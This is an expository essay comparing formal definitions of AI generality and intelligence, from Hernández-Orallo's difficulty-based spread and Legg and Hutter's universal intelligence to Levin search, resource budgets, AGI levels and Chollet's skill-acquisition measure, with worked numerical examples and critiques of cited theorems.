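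The effect of the constant is worse when it appears in an exponent. The definition of universal intelligence weights each task by 2 to the power of minus its complexity, so a difference of 10 bits changes a task's weight by a factor of 1,024. If complexity is used as the measure of difficulty instead, the same difference moves the task only 10 units along the difficulty axis.

Hernández-Orallo concludes that a change of machine can increase an agent's spread by at most a constant that is the same for every agent. This holds for an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it, because the change can blur that cutoff only within c bits. It doesn't hold for agents with mixed results, because changing the machine also changes which tasks share a level of difficulty.

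Suppose the number of items doubles with each bit of difficulty, and an agent solves 80% of them at every level up to 100. A new machine adds two bits to the difficulty of each item the agent solves and leaves the rest unchanged. The solved items at each level now come from two levels down, where there were only a quarter as many, so the agent's success rate drops to 50% at almost every level. Its capability falls from 80 to 51 and its spread rises from 40 to about 53, although no item's difficulty has changed by more than two bits. On a longer scale, both changes would be larger. This machine is contrived, but any language that makes one kind of task slightly easier to program could have a similar, milder effect.

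### A perfect score on a narrow test

An agent tested only on chess problems could score as perfectly general, like the calculator tested only on multiplication, and no choice of difficulty scale can prevent this. Hernández-Orallo accepts that an agent can be general within a test and highly specialised with respect to everything outside it, so the set of tasks must itself be broad.

A test that psychologists designed for people can be narrower than it looks. IQ questions seem varied, but *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a program based on the observation that most of them come in a few formats, such as filling in a missing number or finding an ending that completes two words. Programs of this kind can score reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues) explains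 that such tests measure narrow abilities on the assumption that these reflect broader ones. That assumption may hold for people but fail for machines.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe similarly concluded that the C-test may measure only a part of intelligence. A larger set of tasks would help for a while, but Thórisson and colleagues expect specialized systems to eventually do well on any standard set.

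One response is to choose tasks by the diversity of their solutions. The tester picks a difficulty, then picks a solution of that difficulty at random, with every solution equally likely, and generates a task that it solves. If the tester picked tasks directly, one solution might solve most of the test. With this method, a solution that works for thousands of tasks is no more likely to be picked than one that works for a single task, so a chess specialist would fail nearly every task.

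Two programs can still be written differently and do much the same thing. *Stochastic Tasks* offers a way to check for this, by measuring the distance between two tasks:

distance = 2 × (difficulty of the mixed task) − (difficulty of the first) − (difficulty of the second)

In the mixed task, a coin toss decides which of the two tasks each item comes from. If the two tasks have difficulties of 20 and 30 and their solutions have nothing in common, the mixed task has a difficulty of about 50 and the distance between them is about 50. If the solution to the harder task also solves the easier one, the mixed task has a difficulty of 30 and the distance is only 10. By this measure, a test whose tasks were all far apart would be broad, but measuring the distances requires knowing the solutions that use the fewest resources, and nobody knows these for most tasks of practical interest.

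Most programs of a given length do nothing useful, so a test that samples them evenly consists mainly of tasks nobody cares about. Thórisson and colleagues object that almost completely random tasks are too abstract to relate to the real world. A tester can avoid this by including only useful tasks, but then has to decide what is useful, and an agent's generality will depend on that decision.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

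An ordering of tasks by difficulty that suits one kind of agent may be wrong for another, or for the same kind a few years later. Long multiplication is hard for people and trivial for a calculator. In 2010, the reverse was true of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe predicted that within 10 or 20 years CAPTCHAs would have to become so difficult that people would need several attempts. An agent might get a low generality score only because the tester used a difficulty scale made for a different kind of agent.

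Kt doesn't depend on any agent's results, but it may still not match what a particular agent finds hard, because agents differ in what they have built in. A calculator has multiplication in its circuits, so its shortest program for a product is a single instruction. In effect, each agent has its own reference machine, which may differ from the one used to calculate Kt.

Hernández-Orallo suggests several ways to reduce the mismatch. Testers can use equipment that is new to every agent, build problems from abstract elements that none of the agents has encountered, or compare agents that have grown up in, or adapted to, the same culture. These methods are common in research on animals, but they are harder to apply to a language model because testers seldom know everything in its training data.

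Instead of using a single scale, testers can also rate each item on several kinds of demand, as the ADeLe scheme does with 18 scales. Or they can choose to keep the human scale. If an agent has low generality on that scale, people will find it hard to predict its failures from its successes. This is useful to know even if the agent's results would look more orderly on another scale.

Testers can't choose the difficulty scale after seeing the agent's results, because labelling whatever it solved as easy and whatever it failed as hard would make any agent appear perfectly general. They need to support the difficulty ratings with other evidence, such as calculations of the resources each solution needs or the results of other agents.

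## How do resource limits enter the definition?

An agent with no resource limits would succeed at tasks of any difficulty, so generality would not need to be defined as success up to a certain level. Real agents have limits, but the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence deliberately leaves them out.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter begin with an informal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their setting the agent acts, the environment answers with an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Games, puzzles and most tests fit this description. The formula is

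Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one environment with a 10-bit program counts as much as about a million with 30-bit programs.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average than one that doesn't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the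 definition as a conscientious attempt but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula rewards breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it gets almost no reward outside chess. A crude learning program that only keeps a table of which action brought reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in many environments. But the score, Υ, is a single number, so it can't show whether an agent gained its reward evenly across the simple environments or did very well in some and failed in others.

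The formula also weights environments by complexity rather than difficulty. Legg and Hutter knew the difference and chose complexity because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the environment, not to solutions.

No computer can calculate Υ, because none can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K). A tester could estimate Υ by generating environments at random and replacing K with a computable measure such as Levin complexity. The score also depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a one-bit program for chess, chess alone would have a weight of one half, at least as much as all other environments together. Deep Blue could then score higher than the crude learner. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, but acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant solution.

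The agent with the highest possible Υ is called AIXI. Before each action it considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far, and every future that might follow. No physical machine could do this, but Legg and Hutter don't count that against their definition. They consider adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition needn't mention them. And if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much computation. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

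The rat example is a good argument against raising or lowering an agent's score for the resources it uses. But a difficulty scale requires only that some tasks need more resources than others, and the example has no bearing on whether they do.

Legg and Hutter's formula also fits poorly with their remark, in the same paper, that solving a problem by trying a vast number of possible solutions might not take much intelligence. The formula penalises this only if the agent tries the solutions in its environment, where failed attempts reduce its reward. An agent that tries them all internally between two actions is not penalised.

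### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems use the opposite weighting, in which every possible problem is equally likely. For example, suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to predict the third. Each possible pair of first digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another. An agent that always answers 0 therefore gets four of the eight strings right, and so does one that looks for patterns.

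More computing power would not help either of them, because the first two digits carry no information about the third. The theorems would therefore apply even to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, although people sometimes cite them as if they were about limited resources.

Hernández-Orallo rejects the assumption of equal weights because people, animals and programs do learn. Physical laws and the behavior of other creatures aren't random, and even a computer running random instructions produces output with patterns. Equal weights would make such patterns very rare, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

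### Fixing difficulty first

The last section's method of picking a difficulty first and then drawing a solution at random also solves the problem of weights. At most 2^h solutions have length h, so the tester can give them equal weight, which is impossible for an infinite set of environments.

Every level of difficulty then has the same total weight. Under universal intelligence, the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, so the share left for increasingly complex environments shrinks towards zero, and a few simple environments dominate the score. With equal weight for each level up to a maximum q, an agent's expected success on a random task is its capability divided by q. For example, an agent with a capability of 10 on a scale that ends at 20 should solve half of the tasks.

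A limited version of the no-free-lunch result still holds within each difficulty level. If all solutions of length h are equally likely, each solves only its own task, and the agent learns only whether each attempt worked, then no order of trying them is better than another on average. But agents can still differ in how many solutions they have time to try and in whether they start with the short ones. These differences are enough to make some agents more capable than others, and they make capability depend heavily on resources.

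### What a task needs and what an agent may spend

Resources play two roles in this definition. The resources needed for a task's easiest acceptable solution determine the task's difficulty, and so its place on the horizontal axis of the agent characteristic curve. The tested agent's resource budget affects the height of the curve. Giving a program ten times as long to work on a maze doesn't make the maze any easier, but the program may now solve it.

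A task's difficulty has to be measured by the resources its most efficient solution needs, no matter which agent finds that solution. If a tester instead rated each task by the resources the tested agent used, the measure would be circular, and a wasteful agent would appear to be solving hard tasks.

It is not always obvious whether a limit belongs to the task or to the agent's budget. In Hernández-Orallo's *Stochastic Tasks*, a time limit is part of the task description. If a ten-second limit rules out the easiest solution, the task becomes more difficult because only more demanding solutions remain. A tester could instead treat the ten seconds as the agent's budget. The difficulty then stays the same, but the tester records more failures. Both approaches are legitimate, but they produce different curves of success against difficulty, and a tester who applies the limit to both the task and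 the budget counts it twice.

A task also requires resources beyond those needed to run its solution. Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including the steps for running and verifying candidates. Verification takes few steps when one attempt is enough to judge a candidate, but it can take many when chance affects the result. Distinguishing a solution that works 70% of the time from one that works 60% of the time takes about 240 trials for an error rate below 5%. Giving every candidate that many trials would multiply the number of steps in the search by 240, which adds almost 8 units of difficulty on the logarithmic scale.

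### Why a limited agent should start with easy tasks

Suppose an agent already solves everything up to difficulty 10 and has some effort to spare. Hernández-Orallo compares two ways to spend it, assuming that the effort a task takes is equal to its difficulty. The agent could learn all the tasks between 10 and 11:

effort = ∫ h dh, from 10 to 11 = (121 − 100)/2 = 10.5

This raises its capability by 1. Or it could specialise, learning only a tenth of the tasks at each difficulty but going much further up the scale. The same effort takes it to 17.6:

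effort = 0.1 × (17.6² − 10²)/2 ≈ 10.5

The specialist's curve gains a strip 7.6 wide and 0.1 high, so its capability rises by only 0.76.

Assuming that effort rises in step with difficulty is mild, because if difficulty is Levin complexity, the effort of finding a solution by search doubles with each unit. The specialist can then solve a tenth of the tasks only up to difficulty 10 + log₂ 11, or about 13.5, and gains about 0.35 in area under its curve. The ranking is the same whenever effort rises with difficulty, because a success on an easier task adds as much area and takes less effort. An agent that uses limited resources efficiently therefore produces the step-shaped curve that the measure defines as perfectly general.

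However, this treats all tasks as equally valuable and all levels of difficulty as equally common. The specialist breaks even in the first case if its tasks are worth 1.3 times as much as the others, and in the second if they are worth 2.9 times as much. Animals face some tasks in every generation, such as finding their way around, and Hernández-Orallo expects specialised skills to be worthwhile for these. General ability is worthwhile when the environment keeps changing and the next tasks can't be predicted. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, expect any real intelligence with limited resources to combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and surroundings in which it developed.

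The argument also assumes that learning one task never reduces the effort needed to learn another. But a chess player doesn't learn each position from scratch, and a specialist's tasks probably have a lot in common. If effort equals difficulty, the specialist catches up when this overlap reduces its effort by 30%, which seems modest. If effort doubles with each unit of difficulty, the overlap would have to reduce it by 99%. So the case for generality is strong for an agent that has to search for each solution separately, but rather weak for one whose skills build on each other, unless the general agent's skills do so as well.

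### Storing solutions or searching for them

An agent can reach the same capability by spending different resources. One way is to store a ready-made solution for every task. If difficulty is the length of the solution in bits and there are 2^h solutions of length h, then covering everything up to difficulty Ψ takes

Σ h · 2^h, from h = 0 to Ψ = (Ψ − 1) · 2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits

For a capability of 10, this comes to 18,434 bits, which hold 2,047 solutions. The agent also needs to recognise which task it faces and choose the right solution. Hernández-Orallo assumes that the solutions have nothing in common, since otherwise the agent could compress them. Adding the next level, difficulty 11, would take another 22,528 bits, more than all the earlier levels together.

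The other way is to store almost nothing and search for a solution when a task arrives. Measured by Levin complexity, a task of difficulty h takes about 2^h steps. Hernández-Orallo puts the expected cost for an agent of capability Ψ at 2^(Ψ/2) steps, or 32 steps for a capability of 10. This raises 2 to the power of the average difficulty, which gives the geometric mean of the costs. Anyone paying for the computation would want the ordinary average, and that is much higher because the hardest tasks account for most of the cost:

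(1/Ψ) ∫ 2^h dh, from 0 to Ψ = (2^Ψ − 1)/(Ψ ln 2) ≈ 148 steps, for Ψ = 10

| Capability | Stored solutions, in bits | Search steps, geometric mean | Search steps, ordinary average | Search steps, hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 258 | 6 | 9 | 32 |
| 10 | 18,434 | 32 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 39,845,890 | 1,024 | about 75,600 | 1,048,576 |

The gap between the two averages widens as capability grows. At a capability of 20, the geometric mean is too low by a factor of 74, and a searcher limited to 1,024 steps would fail about half of the tasks it is supposed to solve.

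The store and the searcher produce the same curve, a perfect step, so the store is as general as an agent can be even though all its skills are built in. Hernández-Orallo points out that the distinction between built-in and learned skills is separate from the distinction between narrow and general agents, though we tend to think of built-in skills as narrow and learning as general.

The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected to judging intelligence by behaviour, arguing that a machine could pass for a human in conversation, and so pass the Turing test, by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter respond that what happens inside an agent doesn't matter if it performs well in a wide range of environments. David Dowe proposed also requiring a compressed representation of the subject, which would exclude the table. The generality measure has no such requirement, which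 is consistent with Legg and Hutter's view.

### Brute force can be perfectly general

The searcher in the table is an idealised version of an algorithm devised by Leonid Levin. Levin's algorithm works on any task whose solutions the agent can check, such as finding the password that opens a file. It runs in phases, and phase k has 2^k steps to share among all possible programs. A program L bits long gets 2^(k−L) steps, so each extra bit halves its share. In a programming language where no program is the beginning of another, these shares never add up to more than 2^k.

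A task whose easiest solution is a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 10 + log₂(1,024) = 20. In phase 20, every 10-bit program gets 2^(20−10) = 1,024 steps, exactly enough for this one to finish. The same holds for any other program whose length plus the logarithm of its running time is 20. By the end of phase k, the algorithm has therefore solved every task of difficulty k or less and none harder.

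All the phases up to k take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps together, if we count the cost of checking as part of each program's running time. With a budget of B steps, the algorithm therefore has

capability ≈ log₂ B − 1

A budget of about a million steps (2^20) gives it a capability of 19, and a billion (2^30) gives it 29. Each doubling of the budget adds one unit. The curve is a step function at every budget, except for some blurring when the budget runs out in the middle of a phase. Even then, the spread stays below one unit.

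Generality alone is not a sign of intelligence, because an agent can achieve it by brute force rather than insight. The algorithm has no knowledge and learns nothing from one task to the next, yet it is perfectly general whether its budget is a thousand steps or a trillion. This would still be true if difficulty were measured in steps rather than bits. Capability would then double with each doubling of the budget, but the curve would still be a step function.

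The result holds under three conditions. First, the algorithm must be able to check whether it has succeeded and try again, so this method doesn't work for a single game of chess or a surgical operation. Second, the difficulty scale must use the algorithm's own programming language as its reference machine, or the cutoff between tasks it solves and tasks it fails becomes blurred. Third, difficulty must include running time. Otherwise the algorithm would fail some tasks rated as easy, because their solutions are short but slow to run, while solving tasks rated as harder.

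Knowing an agent's budget allows a better comparison with Levin's search. Suppose an agent reaches a capability of 30 on checkable tasks with 2^20 steps. Levin's search would need 2^31 steps, about 2,000 times as many. This doesn't prove insight, because the agent may have done the work beforehand. Storing every solution up to 30 bits long takes about 62 billion bits, or under 8 gigabytes, and could account for much of the agent's lead. The budget therefore has to include memory and whatever went into building or training the agent, as well as the steps it takes during the test.

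### Putting the budget into the definition

Several older definitions of intelligence mention resource limits in words. Legg and Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and the AI researcher Pei Wang, who described it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines general intelligence as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization". A page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, attributes this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and explains that it compares what an agent achieves with the resources it uses. Chollet's definition, covered in the next section, also concerns efficiency, but in learning new skills.

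*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) defines two measures mathematically. "Pragmatic general intelligence" modifies universal intelligence by using the goals and environments an agent is likely to meet, so that the measure doesn't underrate human-like systems, which are partly specialised. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" divides this ability by the computational resources the agent uses to achieve its goals. The paper also proposes a separate "degree of generality" to distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

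Dividing capability by resources rewards using fewer resources, and this can outweigh everything else. With 2^10 steps, Levin's search has a capability of 9, or 0.0088 per step. With 2^20 steps, its capability is 19, or 0.000018 per step. The score per step falls by a factor of almost 500, even though the algorithm solves everything it did before and much more. Dividing by the logarithm of the steps instead gives 0.9 and 0.95, which is nearly constant. The result depends mostly on the divisor, and no theory determines which one to use. A plain ratio would also rank Legg and Hutter's rat above the human. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency is a key goal for AI, but they keep it separate from intelligence. A tester can do the same here by reporting capability, generality and budget as three figures.

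Two recent papers include the resource budget in the definition and do not divide it. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) scores an agent on each task "given a resource budget", such as a number of calls or an amount of computing time. It groups tasks into test batteries, and batteries into families such as reasoning or planning. An agent's score in a family is its worst result on any battery in that family, and the agent reaches a given level of autonomy by passing a threshold in every family.

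*The Relativity of AGI* defines generality relative to a family of tasks and a budget. The definition also requires the probability of each task and a scoring method. The budget separately limits computation, memory, practice examples, time and tool use. An agent counts as general if it meets nine conditions, including succeeding on most tasks, benefiting from practice, and coping with small changes to a task.

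Stating all this is good practice, since a claim that leaves out the budget is hard to test. But neither paper accounts for task difficulty. An agent that fails 5% of the tasks gets the same credit for breadth whether it fails the easiest or the hardest. In Chojecki's scheme, a single battery that is too hard for everyone gives every agent the same worst score. *The Relativity of AGI* similarly objects that adding one badly chosen task can determine a worst-case score.

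Both papers also offer theorems, but these add much less than the definitions. One of Chojecki's main results is that testing an agent on a well-spread selection of batteries is enough to predict its scores on the batteries in between. The proof assumes that scores can't change faster than a fixed rate between neighbouring batteries, so the conclusion is close to a restatement of the assumption, and nothing shows that real benchmarks behave this way. Another result is that self-improvement requires the signal that guides it to be strong enough relative to the noise. This is a standard fact about the kind of step-by-step optimisation used in machine learning, and it doesn't involve the budget.

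Some of the theorems in *The Relativity of AGI* are true but minor. The paper shows that generality depends on the probabilities of the tasks by putting all the probability on one task that the agent passes, and then on one that it fails. It shows that no agent is general under every set of probabilities by noting that the agent's lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task. Neither argument involves resources, and both apply even to very simple systems that pass some tasks and fail others.

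Other theorems don't support the conclusions the paper draws from them. The paper concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy generality. But its definition tolerates some failures, say 5%, and the proof moves more than that share of the weight onto a task the agent fails, so the change isn't arbitrarily small. Another theorem states that an agent isn't robust if a change makes it do worse on any share of the tasks, however small. This is wrong whenever the definition tolerates failures. If it allows 5% and the agent gets worse on 1%, the agent can still pass.

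One theorem does bring in a limit, on how much information an agent can take from its practice tasks. It bounds the expected gap between the agent's average score on those tasks and its average over all tasks:

expected gap ≤ √(2I/n)

where n is the number of practice tasks and I is the amount of information that the agent retains about them. This is a known result in learning theory. An agent that retains little can't have memorised the practice tasks, so its score on them is a fair guide to its score elsewhere. The paper draws the opposite conclusion, that when I is small, gains seen in practice can't be relied on as evidence of wider gains.

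The paper's definition covers only agents that stay within a budget, so a program can decide whether an agent is general if there are finitely many tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated tasks and the agent may take at most a million steps on each. A tester can run all of them in at most a billion steps and compare the results with the thresholds. Yet the paper's most ambitious theorem states that no program can reliably decide whether an agent is general, so an AI system could never certify its own generality. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has some given property of behaviour. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, so it doesn't apply to agents with a budget. Deciding might still be impossible for an infinite family of tasks, but that would need a different proof.

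## How do other definitions of generality differ?

Most other definitions of generality leave out difficulty. They are based on how many kinds of task an agent can do, how evenly it does them, how it compares with people, or how efficiently it learns. An example with three invented agents and five families of tasks shows how much the choice of definition matters. Each family has items spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10.

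| Agent | What it solves | Language | Arithmetic | Planning | Drawing | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Everything up to difficulty 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Gapped | Everything up to difficulty 8, except music | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Hard-only | Everything from difficulty 4 to 10, nothing easier | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

### Counting task families above a threshold

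The simplest approach is to count the families in which an agent is good enough. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, sets a threshold for each family and defines generality as

(number of families whose average score meets the threshold) / (number of families)

Generality is one of ten axes on Chojecki's scale of AI autonomy. It is measured by how many task families an agent covers, meaning those in which it reaches a threshold score, and an auditor can check this family by family. The ranking of agents depends on the threshold. At 25%, the weak and hard-only agents both cover every family, while the gapped agent covers four out of five. At 50%, the weak agent covers none. At 70%, the hard-only agent covers none either, which puts the gapped agent first. Chojecki suggests basing thresholds on the scores of existing systems or on a fixed performance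 target.

Any such count also depends on how the tester groups the tasks. Splitting music into four families would cut the gapped agent's share from 80% to 50% without changing what the agent can do.

Chojecki then rescales the share, typically so that a strong existing system scores 0 and a reference such as a team of experts scores 1. Suppose the existing system covers 60% of the families and the experts cover them all. An agent that covers 80% then scores 0.5, but the same agent would score 0 if another system that covers 80% became the baseline. The rescaled figure is therefore population-based, like the ability estimates of item response theory. Chojecki's stricter scheme, described in the last section, requires a pass in every family, so the gapped agent would reach no level with a threshold above zero.

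### Evenness across categories

Researchers usually give language-model agents one overall score, a weighted average over several categories of task. This average can hide large differences between categories. In an example from *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a web agent with an overall score of 43.1% solved 61.3% of tasks on social forums but only 14.6% in content management. The paper proposes also reporting the standard deviation of the category scores, which should be low for an agent that does about equally well in every category.

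Zhang and colleagues want both figures reported because a uniformly poor agent has as low a deviation as a uniformly good one, as with variance in the first section. Of the three invented agents, the weak and hard-only ones have a deviation of zero, and the gapped one has a deviation of 32 percentage points.

Even with both figures, a category may have a low score only because its items are harder. Suppose an agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. It scores 100% in a category with items from 0 to 5, 50% in one with items from 0 to 10, and 0% in one with items from 5 to 10. Its deviation is 41 points, worse than the gapped agent's, though this agent has no gap. The web agent's 14.6% might likewise be low because the content management tasks were harder.

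Zhang and colleagues also suggest a definition that compares agents without giving each one a number. It starts from a hierarchy of domains and tasks, perhaps based on the official North American classification of industries, and marks the region where an agent does consistently well. One agent is more generalisable than another if its region contains the other's. An agent that can book flights and hotels therefore ranks above one that can book only flights, but neither can be ranked against an agent that books only restaurants.

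### Levels and grades

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. They treat performance and generality separately. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

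A system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. In the examples that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, Deep Blue is a Virtuoso Narrow AI, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a Superhuman Narrow AI.

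Percentiles are easy to understand, even for people who know nothing about the test, but they require human results for every task. Suppose that in each of the five families an unskilled adult scores 25%, the median skilled adult 50%, and a skilled adult at the 90th percentile 75%. If four families out of five count as "most tasks", the gapped agent is Expert, the hard-only agent is Competent and the weak agent is Emerging. You can't tell from these labels that the gapped agent can't do music or that the hard-only agent fails every easy task.

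*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on these levels, finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. It proposes a taxonomy of the human abilities that an AGI should match.

Fewer tasks count towards generality as the performance target rises. Plotting the number of tasks against the target would give a falling curve, much like an agent characteristic curve but with performance relative to people on the horizontal axis instead of difficulty.

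Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel consider the levels a useful start, but point out that generality is a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they propose five grades, plus a G.0 for systems that can't perform a task in any domain:

| Grade | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
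| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the grades for governance, where generality helps determine whether rules should apply to one sector or to many. But the grades have no threshold for mastery and no rule for separating domains. The weak agent masters no domain if mastery means 50%, but it qualifies for G.4 if mastery means 25%. The grades are also coarse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer and ChatGPT-3.5 could not, yet both are G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on their other scales, for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity.

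### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

The definitions so far rate what an agent can already do. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that would also help with other things, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers.

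Testing more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one. This objection applies to counting families and measuring evenness, and equally to the difficulty-based measure when a tester uses familiar tasks.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and ways of practising, the formula is an average of this ratio:

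generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

All three quantities are shares of the information in the task's solution. Prior knowledge is the share the agent has at the start, and experience is the share it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice.

Suppose a solution takes 100 bits and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. One agent starts with 10 bits of the solution and gains 30 from practice, so its ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Another starts with 50 bits and also gains 30, so its ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Both learn the task, but the second counts as half as intelligent on it because it started with more of the solution.

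Chollet's ratio doesn't include computation, and he discusses efficiency in computing, time and energy separately. If two agents have the same prior knowledge and learn a task from the same three examples, they get the same score, even if one needs a second of computation and the other a year. In the last section, one agent stored solutions and the other searched for them. The ratio would count the stored solutions as prior knowledge but ignore the search steps. A limit on experience is therefore different from a limit on compute, and an agent can often use less experience by using more compute, or the reverse.

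Chollet's definition is hard to apply because testers rarely know how much of a solution an agent started with, and because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. To test agents in practice, Chollet created the ARC puzzles, which rely on a stated set of basic concepts, as close as possible to those people are born with. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games and is covered in the next section.

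Chollet also uses "generality" differently, for the human form of what his paper calls extreme generalisation, the ability to handle entirely new tasks. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game is at the bottom of the same spectrum. It doesn't generalise at all, because no situation in the game is new to its developer. A pocket calculator would also be at the bottom, although it is general for multiplication in Hernández-Orallo's sense.

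### How the definitions rank the three agents

| Measure | Weak | Gapped | Hard-only | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families at 25% or above | 5 | 4 | 5 | Weak and hard-only |
| Families at 50% or above | 0 | 4 | 5 | Hard-only |
| Families at 70% or above | 0 | 4 | 0 | Gapped |
| Standard deviation, in points | 0 | 32 | 0 | Weak and hard-only |
| Level relative to people | Emerging | Expert | Competent | Gapped |
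| Grade, if mastery means 50% | G.0 | G.4 | G.4 | Gapped and hard-only |
| Spread | 0 | 3.2 | 6.9 | Weak |

Each agent ranks first outright on at least one measure. Only spread ranks the hard-only agent below both others, because no other measure in the table depends on which items an agent failed. Spread also ranks the weak agent first, which would mislead anyone who didn't know its capability is only 3, compared with 6.4 for the gapped agent and 6 for the hard-only agent.

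The table leaves out Chollet's definition because that definition depends on how the agents acquired their skills. The weak agent might rank first if it learned from a handful of examples while developers trained the gapped agent on millions and programmed the hard-only agent by hand, and last if these histories were reversed.

### Is human intelligence itself specialised?

Several of these definitions use people as the standard for generality. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this is a mistake. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he calls human intelligence "very specialized", shaped by what was useful for our survival. He argues that if it were general, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason no intelligence can be completely general.

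LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and AI foundation models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

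Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), arguing that with limited memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

Hassabis is describing what an architecture could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun is describing what people can do with limited ones. Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between a framework and the AI agents it produces. The same framework may produce a good household agent from household data and a good web agent from web data, though neither agent can do the other's work. Hassabis's criterion is very easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a 1980s home computer could run any program, including one that learns, so the criterion doesn't explain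 what is special about people.

LeCun's chess example is easier to assess with a difficulty scale. People may lose to computers because the best chess is beyond the limit of human capability, which wouldn't show that people are specialised. But Goldfeder and colleagues make the stronger claim that chess is computationally easy and people are still bad at it. If a 4-kilobyte program can beat the best human players in a trillion steps per game, the Levin complexity of beating them is at most about 32,800 bits, of which the trillion steps contribute only 40. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen probably takes a far longer program, yet most adults can do it. People would therefore have a large spread on this scale, whereas on a scale based on what people find difficult, they would look highly general almost by definition.

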